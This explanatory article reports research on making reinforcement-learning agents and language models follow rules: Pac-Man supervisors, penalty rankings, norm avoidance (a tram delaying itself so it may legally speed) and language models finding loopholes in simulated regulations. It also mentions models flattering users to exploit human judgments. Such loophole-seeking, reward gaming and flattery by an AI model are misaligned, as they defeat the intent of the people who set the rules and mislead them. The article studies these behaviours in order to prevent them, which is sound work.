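Neufeld and colleagues also tested two exceptions over 1,000 games each. The first let Pac-Man eat any ghost for the rest of a game once it had broken the rule. It broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. The second let it eat only ghosts of the same color as the one it had already eaten, and it broke the rule 57 times and ate 68 ghosts. Without either exception, it had eaten about 43 ghosts, and each one was a violation. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that because permitted ghosts earned points, the agent learned to get into situations where it couldn't avoid eating the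 first one. The increase in violations is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible because breaking the rule once gave the agent access to more points.

Later work brought the rules into training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), the supervisor decides when to punish the agent as it learns. The method in the Robohub article also ranks the rules and calculates how large each penalty must be to enforce the ranking. In one test, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It entered a dangerous area once, because it couldn't reach the market otherwise. It then avoided a second one, even though crossing it would have earned more reward.

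A strict ranking can backfire when every useful action carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most important rule is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries a small risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. They therefore train agents with many combinations of penalties and pick the one with the highest value of

(average return ÷ highest possible return) + Σᵢ b^w(i) × (1 − average violations of rule i ÷ most possible violations).

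w(i) is the rank of rule i, with larger numbers for more important rules. Suppose the collision rule is the only rule and has rank 1, there can be at most one collision per trip, and b is 10, the paper's value for Pac-Man. If arriving earns a return of 1 and staying parked earns 0, the car leaves the garage whenever the risk of a collision is below about 10%. That limit is far too high. Raising b to 10,000 lowers it to about 0.01%. So the method can express a trade-off, but somebody has to decide how many missed trips a collision is worth.

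In the 2026 tests, one rule required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, while a less important rule forbade eating any. With the better of two training algorithms, Pac-Man missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate more than one ghost in 5.6%. In most games it therefore ate exactly one, which is probably what someone who gave both rules would want. With the other algorithm, it missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%.

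### Keeping the letter of a rule

An agent can get around a rule if it can bring about one of the rule's exceptions itself. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. Some people apparently did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs, because walking a dog was a permitted reason to go out.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. An agent rewarded for carrying passengers can wait at a stop until it is late, pick up more people and then speed without violating the rule. The obvious fix is to add a scenario that makes the tram leave on time, but people can only do this once they have noticed the loophole.

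Alcaraz looks for a more general solution, in which the agent learns to predict whether each action will make an exception more likely. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. In the simplest version, the agent first minimizes violations, then minimizes its use of exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximizes reward. Two further versions also account for the agent's goals, so a tram may, for example, wait for a crowd at a busy stop and then make up the time legally.

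An agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one of six test problems, while the three versions behaved correctly in four, five and six. Alcaraz designed the problems, each with only a handful of states, and decided what counted as correct. The best version also needs a list of the agent's legitimate goals, so its designers have to write down more of what they intend.

Rewards for following rules can have a similar effect. In logic, a car satisfies the rule that it must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing whenever the crossing is empty. As Robohub explains, an agent rewarded each time it satisfies the rule may therefore prolong its trip to collect more rewards. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalize violations instead, as the Turtlebot's training did.

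Language models can find loopholes in rules written for people. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings with written regulations. Thirty-two of them reproduce real regulations as they stood before officials closed a known loophole. One is a US rule that protects company insiders from insider trading charges if they trade under a plan made in advance. Some insiders made their plans shortly before selling, so in 2022 regulators added a waiting period, which has the same form as the air conditioner's one-minute rule.

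The researchers trained a model in repeated rounds:

1. The model reads the regulation, the way its results will be scored and any rules added so far, and writes several plans. Nothing in its instructions mentions loopholes.
2. A second language model simulates the outcome of each plan and scores it.
3. A plan that breaks an added rule earns nothing. The others earn more the higher they score, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
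4. For each loophole that worked, the system adds a rule that closes it.

This automates the method of adding one rule per fault. The model found 61% of the loopholes that officials had actually closed, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one of them. Most of this ability was there before the training, since the untrained model found 54% when sampled for the same number of plans with no rules added. The model may also have read about famous loopholes, but that can't be the whole explanation. In 20 settings that were moved to invented worlds, about two thirds of the trained model's distinct strategies matched a loophole the researchers had planted.

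Liu and colleagues report that new rules often closed only the shallow loopholes and directed the model toward subtler ones. They also suggest that the loopholes a model finds can show where a regulation needs work. A shop could use a model to look for loopholes in its refund policy before giving the policy to an agent. However, the experiments used written plans and simulated outcomes, so they don't show how often an agent at work would find such loopholes or act on them.

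### Are incomplete rules still worth having?

Harel and Marron make a good case for must and must-not rules. They observe that computer scientists asked how an algorithm works will probably give a short list of principles rather than the code. They rewrote a standard sorting method as eight scenarios, which made the same comparisons and swaps in the same order as the original. In their view, the effort of understanding such a program grows with the sum of the scenarios' sizes, while for an ordinary program it can be closer to the product. They acknowledge that systematic studies have yet to confirm the benefits. Sorting is also an unusually easy case, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is.

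Rules can be useful without covering everything people want. The rule against eating ghosts covers very little of what anyone might want from a Pac-Man player, but with it Pac-Man ate over 97% fewer ghosts and won nearly the same share of games. When Pac-Man couldn't comply, the supervisor's reports showed where and why, which makes an incomplete set of rules easier to improve.

The main alternative is for an agent to learn what people want from examples. Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn from demonstrations that Pac-Man shouldn't eat ghosts. According to Neufeld and colleagues, it ate 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 0.02 or 0.043 for agents with the supervisor, and its average score was slightly higher. The two approaches therefore did about equally well on this rule, but the supervisor was much easier to change. To let Pac-Man eat orange ghosts, the researchers only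 had to delete the part of the rule that protected them, whereas an agent with the rule built into its training would have to learn again.

Demonstrations can convey what nobody thinks to write down. Alcaraz argues that they should also prevent norm avoidance, as long as the demonstrators don't practice it. A tram agent that learned from drivers who leave on time would have no reason to wait until it was running late. This is plausible for situations the drivers encountered, but they can't demonstrate what to do in situations that never came up.

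Agents can also learn from people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Liu and colleagues point out that language models exploit flaws in these judgments too, for example by flattering users or writing longer answers than necessary. Unstated exceptions are a problem for both kinds of learning. If a shop's records show that some customers without receipts got refunds and others didn't, the agent has to guess why. The manager can't read and correct that guess the way they could a written rule.
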